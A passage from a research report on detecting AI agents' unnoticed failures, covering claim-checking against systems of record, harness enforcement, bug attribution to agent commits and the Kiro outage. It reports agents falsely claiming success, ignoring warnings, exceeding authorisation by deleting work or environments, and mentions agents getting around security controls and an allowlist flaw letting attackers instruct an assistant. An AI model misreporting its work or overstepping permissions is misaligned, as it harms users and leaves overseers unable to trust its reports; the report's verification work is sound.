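People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a 5-point scale, and 0.48 points easier to notice, than people who had not experienced it but found it plausible. Only five of 17 participants had experienced an agent getting around security controls, while 13 of 16 had experienced excessive flattery or apologies. Most people rating the rarer failures therefore had to imagine them, which would raise the severity ratings and lower the noticeability ratings. This probably explains only part of the pattern, since average severity ranged from 1.8 to 4.2, a much larger difference than 0.60.

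Participants also know only about the failures they noticed, so someone who had often been misled by false reports might honestly say that it had never happened to them.

Tang and colleagues rated the damage from real failures in a sample of coding sessions. Only 11 of the 16,118 cases were hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent had gone beyond what the developer authorised, for example by finalising a release or deleting work that had not been saved to the project's history. The sample includes only cases in which the developer objected, so it has no unnoticed failures for comparison.

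One result suggests that the sample could be missing important damage. Episodes with faulty code, which the sample probably undercounts, damaged the project or another system in 25% of cases, compared with 8.5% overall. However, the missing cases are probably mostly small errors that did less harm than the ones in the sample.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. Someone was actually harmed in 184 of them, and most of the others were demonstrations or security weaknesses that researchers had reported. The analysis leaves out financial losses because too few sources stated them. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the registry cannot be used to estimate failure rates, because nobody knows how many events were never disclosed.

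None of these datasets measures harm and visibility independently across both noticed and unnoticed failures:

| Source | Measure of harm | Measure of visibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potts and Sudhof | None | Whether the user reacted |
| Tang and colleagues | Damage seen in the conversation | None, because users objected in every case |
| Bai and colleagues | Severity of the security flaw | None, because every case had passed the tests |
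| Wu | None | How long the failure went unnoticed |
| Kumar and colleagues | Whether anyone was actually harmed | None, because every event became public |
| Mittal and colleagues | Users' opinions of scenarios | The same users' opinions |

Broader sources do not show whether the most harmful failures are the least visible either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a language model to rate the severity of errors in trajectories on a scale from 0 to 10, but the score does not show whether a user would have noticed the error. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses severity ratings for 1,498 AI incidents, but someone had to notice each incident before it could be rated.

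### A test that could settle the question

A developer could test the link between harm and visibility with its own data. Reviewers would take a random sample of completed runs, including those that drew no complaint, and compare each result with what the user needed by inspecting the database, running the code or asking the people affected.

The reviewers who rate harm should not see how the user reacted. Otherwise they might rate a failure as serious because the user was angry, or as minor because the user seemed satisfied. Their record should end with the agent's final message and leave out later replies, ratings and retries. Kraishan used a similar precaution. The model that judged whether an agent had noticed a problem was not told whether the run contained a fault.

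Reviewers need a concrete scale for harm, based on criteria such as the cost of repair, the number of people affected and whether the damage can be reversed. They should rate the harm already done separately from the harm that would follow if nobody stepped in. This would show whether hidden failures are worse from the start or only because they last longer.

A second group would record whether the user reacted, without seeing the harm ratings. The developer could also ask a sample of users whether they had noticed anything wrong, but only after recording their normal reactions, because asking may prompt people to look more closely. Wu recommends that incident reports record how long a failure went unnoticed and who finally noticed it. Reviewers could add both details when a failure is discovered later.

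With both sets of ratings, the developer could calculate the share of failures that are invisible, the average harm from visible and invisible failures, and the total harm from each. It could also check whether the most severe failures are less visible than the rest, which an average can hide.

This question is hard to answer mainly because severe failures are rare. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 runs and find 500 failures, only ten of them severe. If eight of those ten were invisible, the true share of severe failures that are invisible could plausibly be anywhere between 44% and 97%. The developer could get a better estimate by sampling more of the runs in which the agent was able to delete data, move money or change permissions, and then adjusting for having oversampled them.

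## Checking the result instead of the report

Reviewers have time to inspect only a small share of an agent's runs, but a program can check some claims in every run. For example, if an agent tells a customer that it has issued a refund, the program can look for the payment in the ledger.

### A procedure for checking claims

1. Extract each claim about a completed action from the agent's final message, along with details such as the order number and the amount.
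2. Match the claim to a tool call in the trajectory that could have carried out the action.
3. Query the system of record through a connection that the agent does not control.
4. Compare the record with the claim, detail by detail.
5. If the result can still change, repeat steps 3 and 4 after a delay.
6. Label the run.

A language model can do step 1, finding the agent's claims, because agents word them in many ways. Ordinary code can do most of the rest. Language models are poor judges of whether a task succeeded, but step 1 doesn't require that judgment. If the model misses a claim, that claim will not be checked.

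Step 2 helps explain a failure, since the agent may have made no call or made one that the tool rejected. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) describes a system that accepts a step as complete only if a model can cite evidence for it in the record of tool calls and fixed checks also pass. But the system does not check every statement in the agent's final reply, so the reply can be wrong even when the internal record is right. The procedure above therefore starts from the message the user reads.

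For step 6, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proposes three labels: supported, contradicted and undecidable. In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log names no approval, and the firm has lost its approval log for that hour. Somebody may have approved the email, so the right label is undecidable. Zhao also wants the firm to set the rule for each label before anyone looks at the records.

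### A refund that fails after the payment service accepts it

Suppose a shop's agent writes, "Your refund of $40 has been issued," but never requested the refund. Step 2 finds no call and step 3 finds no payment, so the program can label the claim contradicted within minutes.

A refund that the agent did request takes longer to check. Adyen's *Refund*, a guide for shops that use the payment company Adyen, explains that the service first replies "received". It later sends a notification marked "success: true", but this means only that the request passed Adyen's own checks and went to the card network. The network can still reject the refund a few days later. The program's results might look like this:

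| When | What the payment service shows | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A minute after the message | A request for the right order and amount, with the status "received" | Undecidable for now |
| The next day | The request has gone to the card network | Supported so far |
| Day 5 | The card network has rejected the refund | Contradicted |

A program that stopped on the second day would have recorded a success. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a similar guide from another payment company, says the money from a failed refund can take up to 30 days to return to the shop's balance. The shop then has to find another way to pay the customer, and if nobody there notices the failure, the shop keeps the customer's money.

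Both companies describe such failures as rare and send a notification when one happens. A shop could rely on these notifications instead of querying every refund for a month, but it would miss failures whenever the program that receives the notifications stopped working. One last query after 30 days would catch most of the missed failures.

The label should also distinguish a claim that was false when the agent made it from an action that failed afterwards. In the table, the agent did request the refund, and the shop's problem is that nobody followed up. The customer is without the money in both cases, but retraining the agent would help only with false claims. The agent could also word its message more carefully, for example as "I have requested your refund", which would still be true on day 5.

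Whoever writes the comparison needs to know the payment system well. According to Stripe, a refund made soon after the purchase can appear as a reversal, which removes the original charge from the customer's statement instead of adding a separate credit. A program that looked for a credit would wrongly label this refund as missing.

### What to compare

A postcondition is a condition that must hold after an action. *StateMirror* (2026) gives the usual definition from program checking, in which the output should satisfy a postcondition Q if the input satisfies a precondition P. For a refund, P might be that the customer paid for the order, and Q might be that the ledger contains exactly one refund for that order and amount.

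Checking that a record exists is not enough. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use this postcondition for an agent that enters invoices:

C = (the row exists) ∧ (its invoice number is right) ∧ (its amount is right)

A program that tested only the first part would accept a row with the wrong amount.

Reading back after a write means fetching a record again after changing it. This catches changes that a tool reported but did not save, or saved only in part. The read can come too early, because some databases take a while to show a change everywhere. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let the check return true, false or unknown, and their program waits and reads again if the result is unknown.

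Checking the result matters most when a tool carries out an action but its reply gets lost. An agent that takes the silence for a failure may repeat the action. A simulation with frequent faults like this compared two agents. One was told to retry without checking. The other had a program that first checked whether the action had already happened and marked repeated requests so that the server could recognise them. In a task that included sending a welcome message to a new customer, the program reduced runs with duplicated actions from 72% to 20% and raised runs that reached the right end state from 64% to 100%. Each figure comes from only 25 runs with one small model, and the agent without the check was told to behave carelessly, so real gains may be smaller.

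An invariant is a rule that should hold whatever the task is. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many tumour samples have passed a quality check. For any two conditions A and B that are each either true or false of a sample,

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

where N is the number of matching samples. If there are 120 tumour samples and 90 have passed, the program gets 90 + 30 = 120. If the catalogue ignores the quality condition, it returns 120 both times, and 120 + 120 is not 120. The program can tell that something is wrong without knowing that the right answer is 90.

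Reconciliation is a regular comparison of two separate records of the same events. Let A be the refunds that the agent announced last week and L the refunds in the payments ledger:

- A \ L contains refunds that the agent announced but the shop did not pay.
- L \ A contains refunds that the shop paid but the agent did not announce, including duplicates.
- For refunds in both, the program compares the amounts.

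The claim-checking procedure starts from the agent's message, so it can't find the refunds in L \ A, which the message omits. Auditors likewise check separately whether recorded events happened and whether the record includes every event.

The two records should come from different sources. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the records of an agent's software. The software's own log was protected against later changes, but checking it revealed none of the 28, because the protection could show only whether anyone had altered the entries after the software wrote them. A log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

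| Check | Example of what it catches | Example of what it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Postcondition | A refund for the wrong amount | A second refund, if the condition does not limit the number |
| Reading back after a write | A change that the database never saved | A refund that the card network rejects later |
| Invariant | A search that ignored one of its conditions | An error that affects every count in a consistent way |
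| Reconciliation | A refund that the agent never mentioned | An error that appears in both records |

### Making agents measure before they claim

In Advani's telecom results, agents falsely reported success in only 3% of failures, which suggests that they may make fewer false claims when somebody can check the result. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) tested a related idea by having the agent check its own work.

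Agents on four models wrote code for 3D designs of mechanical parts, such as brackets and shafts. Each model tried each of 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts per condition. In one condition, the agent wrote the code once and could then claim to be done. In the other, a program built the part and sent the agent the part's actual measurements, but did not indicate whether they were right. The program rejected any claim of completion until the agent had received the measurements of its final version.

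The researchers counted a silent failure when the agent produced a valid part and claimed to be done, but the part failed at least one requirement.

| | Agent writes the code once | Agent must measure before claiming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims of completion | 153 of 156 | 126 of 156 |
| Silent failures | 22 of 156 | 5 of 156 |
| Share of claims that were right | 64.1% | 96.0% |
| Correct parts | 64.1% | 77.6% |

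The rise from 64.1% to 96.0% overstates the benefit for unnoticed failures. The researchers' counts imply that 33 of the 55 false claims in the first condition were about code that produced no valid part, a failure a user would probably notice. Among claims about valid parts, the correct share rose from 82% to 96%.

To separate the effect of the rule from that of the measurements, Rodrigues and colleagues also gave agents the same measurements but let them claim completion without waiting for the latest ones. These agents had 14 silent failures, compared with 5 under the rule, and 67.6% of their claims were right. The rule therefore seems to matter more than the measurements alone. However, the difference in silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056), and the researchers ran this comparison three months later for two of the models.

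The rule ensures that an agent receives the measurements, but the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from them. One agent had to make a cylinder with a hole all the way through. It noted that the hole stopped halfway but still claimed to be done. The method also requires agents to read about 13 times as much text per attempt.

### Warnings that agents ignore

An agent may use a bad result even after a program warns it about the result. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) studied this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, using faulty APIs. An API is an interface that programs use to request data from each other, and a faulty one might ignore part of a request and return a plausible number with no error.

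Of 15 public research APIs, 11 gave a misleading answer of this kind to at least one request with a plausible mistake. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225 when the researchers misnamed a filter.

The main experiment used a simulated catalogue of 400 records. Agents on seven models had to report how many records met two or three conditions, and the catalogue returned only the count, so they could not check the records themselves. The harness, the program that runs an agent's tool calls, tested each count with the rule N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A). The researchers compared several ways of using the result of that test:

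| What the harness did | Wrong answers, average | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| Warned the agent, which had permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| Withheld the count and rejected unchecked answers | 1.7% | 0–3.7% |

After a warning, the agents' stated confidence dropped, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. In a related test, a second model flagged suspicious counts, but agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

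Permission to give no number helped a lot on average, but some models still gave wrong answers in more than half of the runs. Only enforcement by the harness worked on every model. The harness also told agents that they could answer "cannot be determined", so the 1.7% reflects both enforcement and permission. Newer models needed enforcement too. With a warning and permission, GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong in only 2.3% of runs, but the related GPT-5.6 Luna was wrong in 45.1%. Enforcement cut Luna's rate to 1.4%.

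Blocking answers helps only if the harness has good evidence. When it blocked answers based on the judgment of a second model that had not received the count test results, 70.8% of answers were still wrong.

Enforcement also makes agents leave many questions unanswered. Under these faults, protected agents almost always answered that they could not determine the count. They gave the correct count in only 2.4% of runs, compared with 16.4% for unprotected agents. Dip and colleagues estimate that if a quarter of calls were faulty, unprotected agents would answer 90% of questions and get about a quarter of those answers wrong, while protected agents would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong. Giving up some answers to avoid errors makes sense for a payment but perhaps not for a rough estimate.

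A clear error can help an agent recover. In a test on nine real APIs, agents received instructions with one wrong filter name. When the harness rejected any request with a name not on the API's published list, wrong answers fell from 89.8% to 21.0% and correct ones rose from 3.5% to 70.8%.

### Where these checks fall short

Someone has to specify the right end state. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a system that checks the evidence for each task against that task's definition of "done". But the gym's developer would have left refunds out of such a definition, as they did in the original request. Written requirements can also be ambiguous. In Rodrigues and colleagues' study, the instructions for one bracket could be read as calling for a base 40 or 48 mm deep. This task produced 13 of the 31 silent failures across the two conditions in the table and a third condition with a separate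 checking agent. With the bracket task excluded, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 of 144 attempts.

The system of record can be wrong or out of date. In a task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user tells the agent that the finance department approved a refund by phone but nobody has recorded the approval yet. Company policy sensibly requires a recorded approval, so the agent should not confirm the refund, even though finance may well have approved it. In the clinic, by contrast, the merged entry matches the agent's report, so comparing the two would reveal no error.

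A check can also miss unwanted side effects. In Mansoor and colleagues' invoice task, the agent without protection reached the correct end state in 96% to 100% of runs, depending on how often tools failed, but it also duplicated actions in 32% to 76% of runs. To find such effects, a program has to examine more than the record the agent was supposed to change, for example by counting every change made from the agent's account.

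A check can also fail to run without anyone noticing, as 67 of Wu's did, or be too weak. Rodrigues and colleagues found that their first set of checks was too lenient. For example, it accepted an 8 mm thick plate with holes 5 mm deep, although the holes should have gone all the way through. When they regraded 519 stored attempts with stricter checks, they found 48 silent failures, 17 of which the first set had passed.

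### Testing a check with planted faults

Fault injection means deliberately causing a fault to see whether a check catches it. In Adyen's test system, the shop can do this by making a payment with "refund failed" as the cardholder's name and then refunding it. Adyen accepts the refund request and later sends a notification that the refund failed. If the shop's program still labels the claim as supported, the check does not work.

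The test should cover the whole procedure, because a developer who tests only the comparison in step 4 will not discover that step 1 misses unusually worded claims. The developer should also include genuine refunds, because a check that labels every claim as contradicted would catch every planted fault. Zhao suggests also deleting some records to see whether the check returns "undecidable" when it lacks evidence.

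A perfect score on a small test leaves room for doubt, and it applies only to the kinds of fault that somebody planted. After finishing their system, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the system on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. The check never raised an alarm in 36 tasks with one of the new faults, in which the catalogue also counted records with related words.

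Regular tests limit how long a broken check can go unnoticed. A shop that plants a false refund claim every Monday will find out within about a week if its check stops catching such claims. It should plant them in a test account to keep them out of its real books. But if the password for the live ledger expires, the check may still pass its Monday test even though it can no longer look up real refunds. So the program should also raise an alarm when it can't reach the live ledger or when the number of refunds it has checked suddenly drops.

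## Tracing bugs and incidents back to an agent's change

Automatic checks catch only the faults that somebody thought to look for. People discover other faults when a customer complains or a system fails, and engineers then have to find the cause. If they trace the fault to an agent's change, the developer learns of a failure that the user missed when accepting the work.

### The chain of evidence

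Suppose members of the gym complain that their bills leave out refunds. To blame the agent, an investigator has to establish five things:

| Link | Question | Answer in this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident | What went wrong? | A member paid $40 too much |
| Fix | Which change repaired it? | A developer added a rule for refunds |
| Bug-introducing commit | Which earlier change put the fault there? | The one that created the billing function |
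| Authorship | Who or what wrote that change? | The commit message names a coding agent |
| Causation | Would the harm have happened without it? | Probably not, since a version with the rule bills the member correctly |

Some cases drop out at every step. As an invented example, suppose half of the faults that agents cause lead to a reported incident. Engineers find the fix for 80% of those incidents, trace 60% of the fixes to the right commit, and find a sign of the agent in half of those commits. They would then trace 12 of every 100 faults to an agent (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12).

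### How SZZ finds the commit

The usual method for finding the commit that introduced a bug is SZZ, which comes from *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* (Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, 2005) and is named after its authors' initials. SZZ starts from the fix. For each line that the fix deleted or changed, it uses a command such as `git blame` to find the earlier commit that last touched that line, and treats that commit as a possible source of the bug.

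Here is an invented history of the gym's billing code:

| Commit | Author | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Agent | Creates the billing function, without a rule for refunds |
| B | Developer | Adds a late fee for bills more than 30 days overdue, although the gym wanted it to start at exactly 30 days |
| C | Agent | Renames the variable `days_late` to `days_overdue` |
| D | Developer | Fixes the late fee |
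| E | Developer | Fixes the refunds |

Commit D changes one line, which Git records as a deletion and an addition:

```diff
- if days_overdue > 30:
+ if days_overdue >= 30:
```

SZZ traces the deleted line to commit C, where the agent renamed the variable, and so attributes the developer's mistake to the agent. Without C, it would have correctly traced the line to commit B. Renaming is a kind of refactoring, which changes how code is written but not what it does. If an agent refactors a whole project, SZZ can attribute many older bugs to it.

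Commit E adds two lines that subtract refunds and deletes nothing. SZZ therefore has no line to look up and can't trace the fault to commit A, where the agent introduced it. In the same history, SZZ wrongly attributes another bug to the agent.

The method can also fail when the fault is in configuration. Suppose an agent shortens a timeout in a settings file, payments start to fail, and a developer fixes this by making the payment code retry. The fix and the cause are in different files, so looking up the history of the lines the developer changed won't find the agent's change. If the agent instead changed the setting in a cloud provider's control panel, the code history has no record of it.

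*AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in which 17.47% of bug fixes only added lines. In another 7.20%, the fix and the bug-introducing commit changed different files. Together, these make up nearly a quarter of the fixes.

### Letting an agent search the history

Linux developers often name the commit that introduced a bug when they fix it, so researchers can compare a method's answers with theirs. Precision P is the share of the commits named by the method that are correct, and recall R is the share of the correct commits that it names. The F1 score combines them:

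F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) tested several methods on 200 Linux fixes. The original SZZ had a precision of 0.49 and a recall of 0.60, for an F1 of 0.54. Six later versions add rules, such as ignoring comments or refactoring, or picking the most recent suspect commit, but all six scored lower than the original on these fixes. The best earlier method, in which a language model assesses the suspect commits, reached an F1 of 0.64.

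Risse and Böhme then had Claude Code investigate. In their first design, the agent looks at a version from the middle of the file's history, decides whether the bug is already there, and continues in the earlier or later half until few commits remain. This scored 0.77. A simpler design, which scored 0.81, gives the agent every commit that touched the repaired files. The agent picks short search terms from the fix and looks for them in those commits. For the gym's refunds, it might search for "charge.status" and find commit A.

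A better model alone does not explain the gain. When Risse and Böhme put Claude Opus 4.5 into the best earlier method, that method's score rose only from 0.64 to 0.65. Memorisation alone does not explain it either, since the halving design scored 0.81 on 100 fixes published after the model's training data ended.

Lyu and colleagues' AgentSZZ gives a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, five tools for searching a project's history and up to 15 steps. Its F1 was up to 27.2% higher than the best earlier method's. Recall rose by up to 60% for fixes that only add lines and by up to 300% when the bug and the fix were in different files. These are relative gains, and the older methods found few such cases.

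*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code even more freedom. It got the whole project and the fix, with no list of suspect commits and no instructions on how to search. On 79 fixes to Java programs, it scored 0.771, compared with 0.696 for Risse and Böhme's simpler design. In about 80% of runs, it read through the list of past commits before examining individual changes.

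Some of Claude Code's apparent mistakes turned out to be errors or ambiguities in the answer key. After the researchers revised the key, its score rose to 0.938. That figure may be slightly too high, because they found the problems by studying the cases Claude Code had got wrong. Errors in the key that matched Claude Code's answers would have been harder to spot.

These are large improvements after 20 years of little progress. But at an F1 of 0.81, roughly one answer in five is still wrong, which matters if a company wants to blame a particular person or product. Claude Code's approach also relies on commit messages to decide where to look, so it could miss a change if the agent that made it wrote a misleading message. All of these methods search the code's history, so none would find a setting that somebody changed in a control panel.

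### Evidence of who wrote the code

Finding the commit does not settle who wrote it. Git records a name and an email address, but a person can commit an agent's code under their own name. Investigators therefore look for other traces:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-author line in the commit message | A particular tool took part | The user switches it off, or deletes it when combining several commits |
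| Bot account or email address | The agent made the commit itself | A person copies the code and commits it |
| Session log | The request, the agent's steps and the resulting change | The log stays on one laptop, or the company deletes it |
| Line-by-line provenance record | Which lines came from which model and conversation | A tool does not support the format, or a developer rewrites the history |

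Line-by-line records are the newest way to trace code back to an agent. In early 2026, the company behind Cursor proposed a format called Agent Trace, which links ranges of lines to the model and conversation that produced them. An open-source tool, Git AI, stores similar information in notes attached to commits. These records are useful only if developers' other tools keep them intact, and most existing code has no such records.

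A co-author line is much less precise because it shows that an agent took part in a commit but not which lines it wrote, so the faulty line may come from the person. A missing co-author line is even weaker evidence that a person wrote the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Claude Code always leaves a signature, while the suggestions GitHub Copilot makes as a programmer types leave none.

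Session logs are the best evidence because they can also show why the agent made the change. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct their models' intrusions months later because they had kept such records. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days will often no longer have the relevant one when it investigates a bug. In one collection of 212 bugs from well-known projects, half were fixed at least 88 days after the faulty change.

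### The Vibe Security Radar

The best-known attempt to trace bugs all the way back to an AI tool's change is the Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker run by the Systems Software & Security Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology. ("Vibe coding" means having AI write code from plain-language instructions.) It looks for security flaws that AI coding tools introduced. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, the researcher Hanqing Zhao says nobody had tracked these flaws before.

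Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes the method:

1. Collect public security advisories, including entries in the CVE list, a catalogue of known vulnerabilities.
2. Find the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
3. Trace the fix to earlier commits in the manner of SZZ, using only the files that a language model considers relevant to security.
4. Search those commits for the signatures of 40 AI coding tools, such as co-author lines and bot email addresses.
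5. Have a language model decide whether each signed commit really introduced the vulnerability.

The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* reports that the team had found 74 cases among 43,849 advisories by 20 March 2026. The newest count, on Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, is 78 cases, 43 of them rated critical or high, among 46,831 advisories up to 24 March. The tracker seems not to have been updated since then, because Panorama's *Vibe Coding* found the same figures on it in July or later.

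One of the 78 is in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that users can reach through messaging apps. OpenClaw kept a list of people allowed to give it instructions, but it checked senders' display names against that list, and senders can choose their own display names. An attacker could therefore give it instructions by using a display name on the list. An ordinary test with one permitted and one forbidden sender would probably have passed.

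Hanqing Zhao told The Register that the 74 cases are a lower bound. OpenClaw had more than 300 security advisories and appeared to be written largely by AI, but most traces of AI were gone, and the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Based on projects like this, the team estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 370 to 740 cases.

The true number seems very likely to be higher, because the method loses cases at every step. The tracker has a recorded fix for only 24% of the advisories. The tracing step may also miss fixes that only add lines, and security fixes often add a missing protection, as in many of Bai and colleagues' cases. The language model in the last step can inflate the number by wrongly confirming a case, but this is probably a smaller problem.

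The factor of five to ten is much less certain. For OpenClaw, it would mean that AI introduced about 100 to 200 of the roughly 300 vulnerabilities, which is plausible for that project. Other projects may use less AI or leave more of the signatures in place.

### Why signed code looks worse

The Radar can count an AI tool's mistakes only if the tool signs its commits. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities that researchers could otherwise trace. One signs 95% of its commits and the other 10%. The Radar would find about 95 cases for the first and 10 for the second, although both did equal harm. The first tool's maker could improve its apparent record by turning the signature off, and investigators would lose useful evidence.

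A count is also hard to interpret without the number of changes that could have gone wrong. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Radar's monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. If agents wrote six times as much code in March as in January, their code was no more dangerous than before. The count may also have risen because more tools had started signing their commits.

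Dividing the 78 cases by all 46,831 advisories gives 0.17%, and dividing them by the roughly 11,200 with a known fix gives 0.7%. Neither figure measures the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes, because the remaining advisories include an unknown number of AI-written cases. Hanqing Zhao made the same point to The Register, warning against reading the count as a ratio.

Even a bug rate per change means little for agents without a rate for people to compare it with. Suppose investigators trace 30 bugs to 10,000 changes by agents and 60 bugs to 30,000 changes by people. Agents caused fewer bugs in total but more per change (3 per 1,000 against 2 per 1,000). To conclude that agents are worse, the investigators would also have to check that both groups did similar work on similar projects, and that bugs had the same amount of time to appear in both sets of changes.

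### Agents' changes compared with people's

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project had accepted) from five coding agents with the same number from people. All came from Python projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. The researchers divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and took equal numbers from agents and people in each.

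The researchers searched for later commits with words such as "bug" or "fix" in the message and used the SZZ algorithm to trace them back to the commits that introduced the bugs. In all four periods, agents' pull requests were less likely than people's to contain a bug-introducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021), and even then it was negligible in size.

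This is the most direct comparison available, and it provides no evidence that the agents' accepted changes caused more bugs. But the researchers used a crude version of SZZ. In an earlier test they cite, it had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, so most of the commits it flagged had not caused the bugs traced to them.

Errors like these can make a real difference between agents and people look smaller. Suppose 10% of agents' pull requests and 20% of people's really introduced a bug. A method that flags 67% of the faulty ones and 18% of the harmless ones would flag 23% of the agents' and 28% of the people's, making a twofold difference look small. The same would happen if people had the lower rate. Some of the "human" pull requests may also contain unsigned AI code, which would make the groups look more alike.

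The two groups may also have done different work, since the researchers matched projects and periods but not types of task. Agents most often worked on documentation, dependencies (the outside code that a program uses) and tests, where a mistake may be less likely to break the program. The researchers also compared only accepted changes, and reviewers had rejected 23% of the agents' pull requests in the full dataset, so the result applies to agents and their reviewers together.

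The agents' share of bug-introducing pull requests fell significantly between the second and third periods. This could be because the models improved, but newer changes have also had less time for their bugs to surface.

### Do agents repeat old mistakes?

Researchers can give agents a task that went wrong in the past instead of waiting for the agents' own bugs to appear. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests from 35 popular projects. In each pair, the first pull request passed review but left behind a defect, which the second repaired. The median gap between the two was 88 days. For 129 of the defects, the test failed because the program produced a wrong result rather than stopping with an error.

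One pair comes from Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs. A contributor changed Pytest so that it looked for a standard marker file to recognise the separate environments in which programmers install packages. The change passed its tests and review. But environments made with the popular tool conda lacked this file, so Pytest began running tests that belonged to installed packages. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

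The researchers looked for pairs of changes, one that introduced a defect and a later one that repaired it, by searching for comments like "introduced in" and by using SZZ, which traces repaired lines back to earlier changes. A language model then checked the candidate pairs, and the researchers ran the repair's tests on the code from just after the first change. If the tests passed, the defect was not there yet, and they dropped the pair. A failing test is much stronger evidence than line tracing alone. It shows that the defect was present after the first change, but not that it was absent before.

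Agents running on 11 models then attempted each original task without being told about the later defect. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks but only 14.8% without the defect, so about three-quarters of their apparently successful solutions contained at least part of it. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 24.5% of the tasks without the defect. The agents rarely anticipated the problem on their own, but they could usually write the correct code once the researchers described it, resolving an average of 91.2% of cases.

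Asking the agent to anticipate problems raised Claude Opus 5's result by 11 percentage points, but such prompts often made agents worse at the original task. Popular add-on instructions for code review did not help.

The 14.8% measures how well agents avoid mistakes that have already fooled developers and reviewers. The collection includes only changes in which the original developer missed the defect, so those developers would all score zero. It leaves out the many changes that people got right, some of which an agent might get wrong. The figure therefore can't be used to conclude that agents are worse than people, or to estimate how often agents' everyday code contains a bug.

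### Following flaws forward

Tracing a bug back from its fix misses every fault that nobody has repaired. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) started instead from 302,579 signed commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects. Like Cynthia and colleagues, they scanned the code before and after each change to find new issues. They then checked whether each issue was still in the latest version of the project.

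The scans found 484,366 new issues. About 89% were code smells, 6% were correctness issues such as undefined variables, and 5% were possible security problems. Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the code.

The share that remained was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old, so it did not fall steadily with age. This suggests that most of the issues that disappear do so early and the rest can stay for a long time. The comparison is rough, though, because the older issues came from older tools and different projects. An issue can also disappear without anyone noticing it, for example when a developer deletes the whole file.

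The 484,366 issues came from only 9.1% of the commits, which averaged about 18 issues each. One forgotten definition can produce a warning everywhere the program uses that name, so the share of commits with a new issue is a better measure than the number of issues. That share ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but the tools may have done different work, so this is not a fair ranking.

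The assistants fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. Liu and colleagues followed only AI-written commits, so we do not know whether people would have done better.

This method does not depend on users noticing anything, but a scanner, like the one in Cynthia and colleagues' study, recognises only general kinds of mistake. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the reported issues were real. In about 85% of cases, the method correctly identified whether an issue had survived.

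### Involvement and cause in the Kiro outage

Even when everyone agrees that an agent made a change, they may disagree about whether it caused the harm. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a system at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025. The newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

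Amazon objected to this account, saying that the cause was user error, not AI, because an engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to look at their costs, in one region. Amazon also said that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action.

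The two accounts can both be largely true. The agent could not have deleted the environment without the excessive permissions, and the permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen a different repair. In Reason's terms, the permissions were a latent condition and the deletion was the active failure. Amazon emphasised the permissions, while the Financial Times emphasised the deletion.

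Whether the agent's involvement was a coincidence is a separate question, and it depends on a comparison with people. Let r_a be the chance that an agent with these permissions wrongly deletes a live environment during a job, and r_h the chance that an engineer does so during the same job. If r_a is higher, the share of the agent's deletions that would not have happened with an engineer is at least

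(r_a − r_h) / r_a

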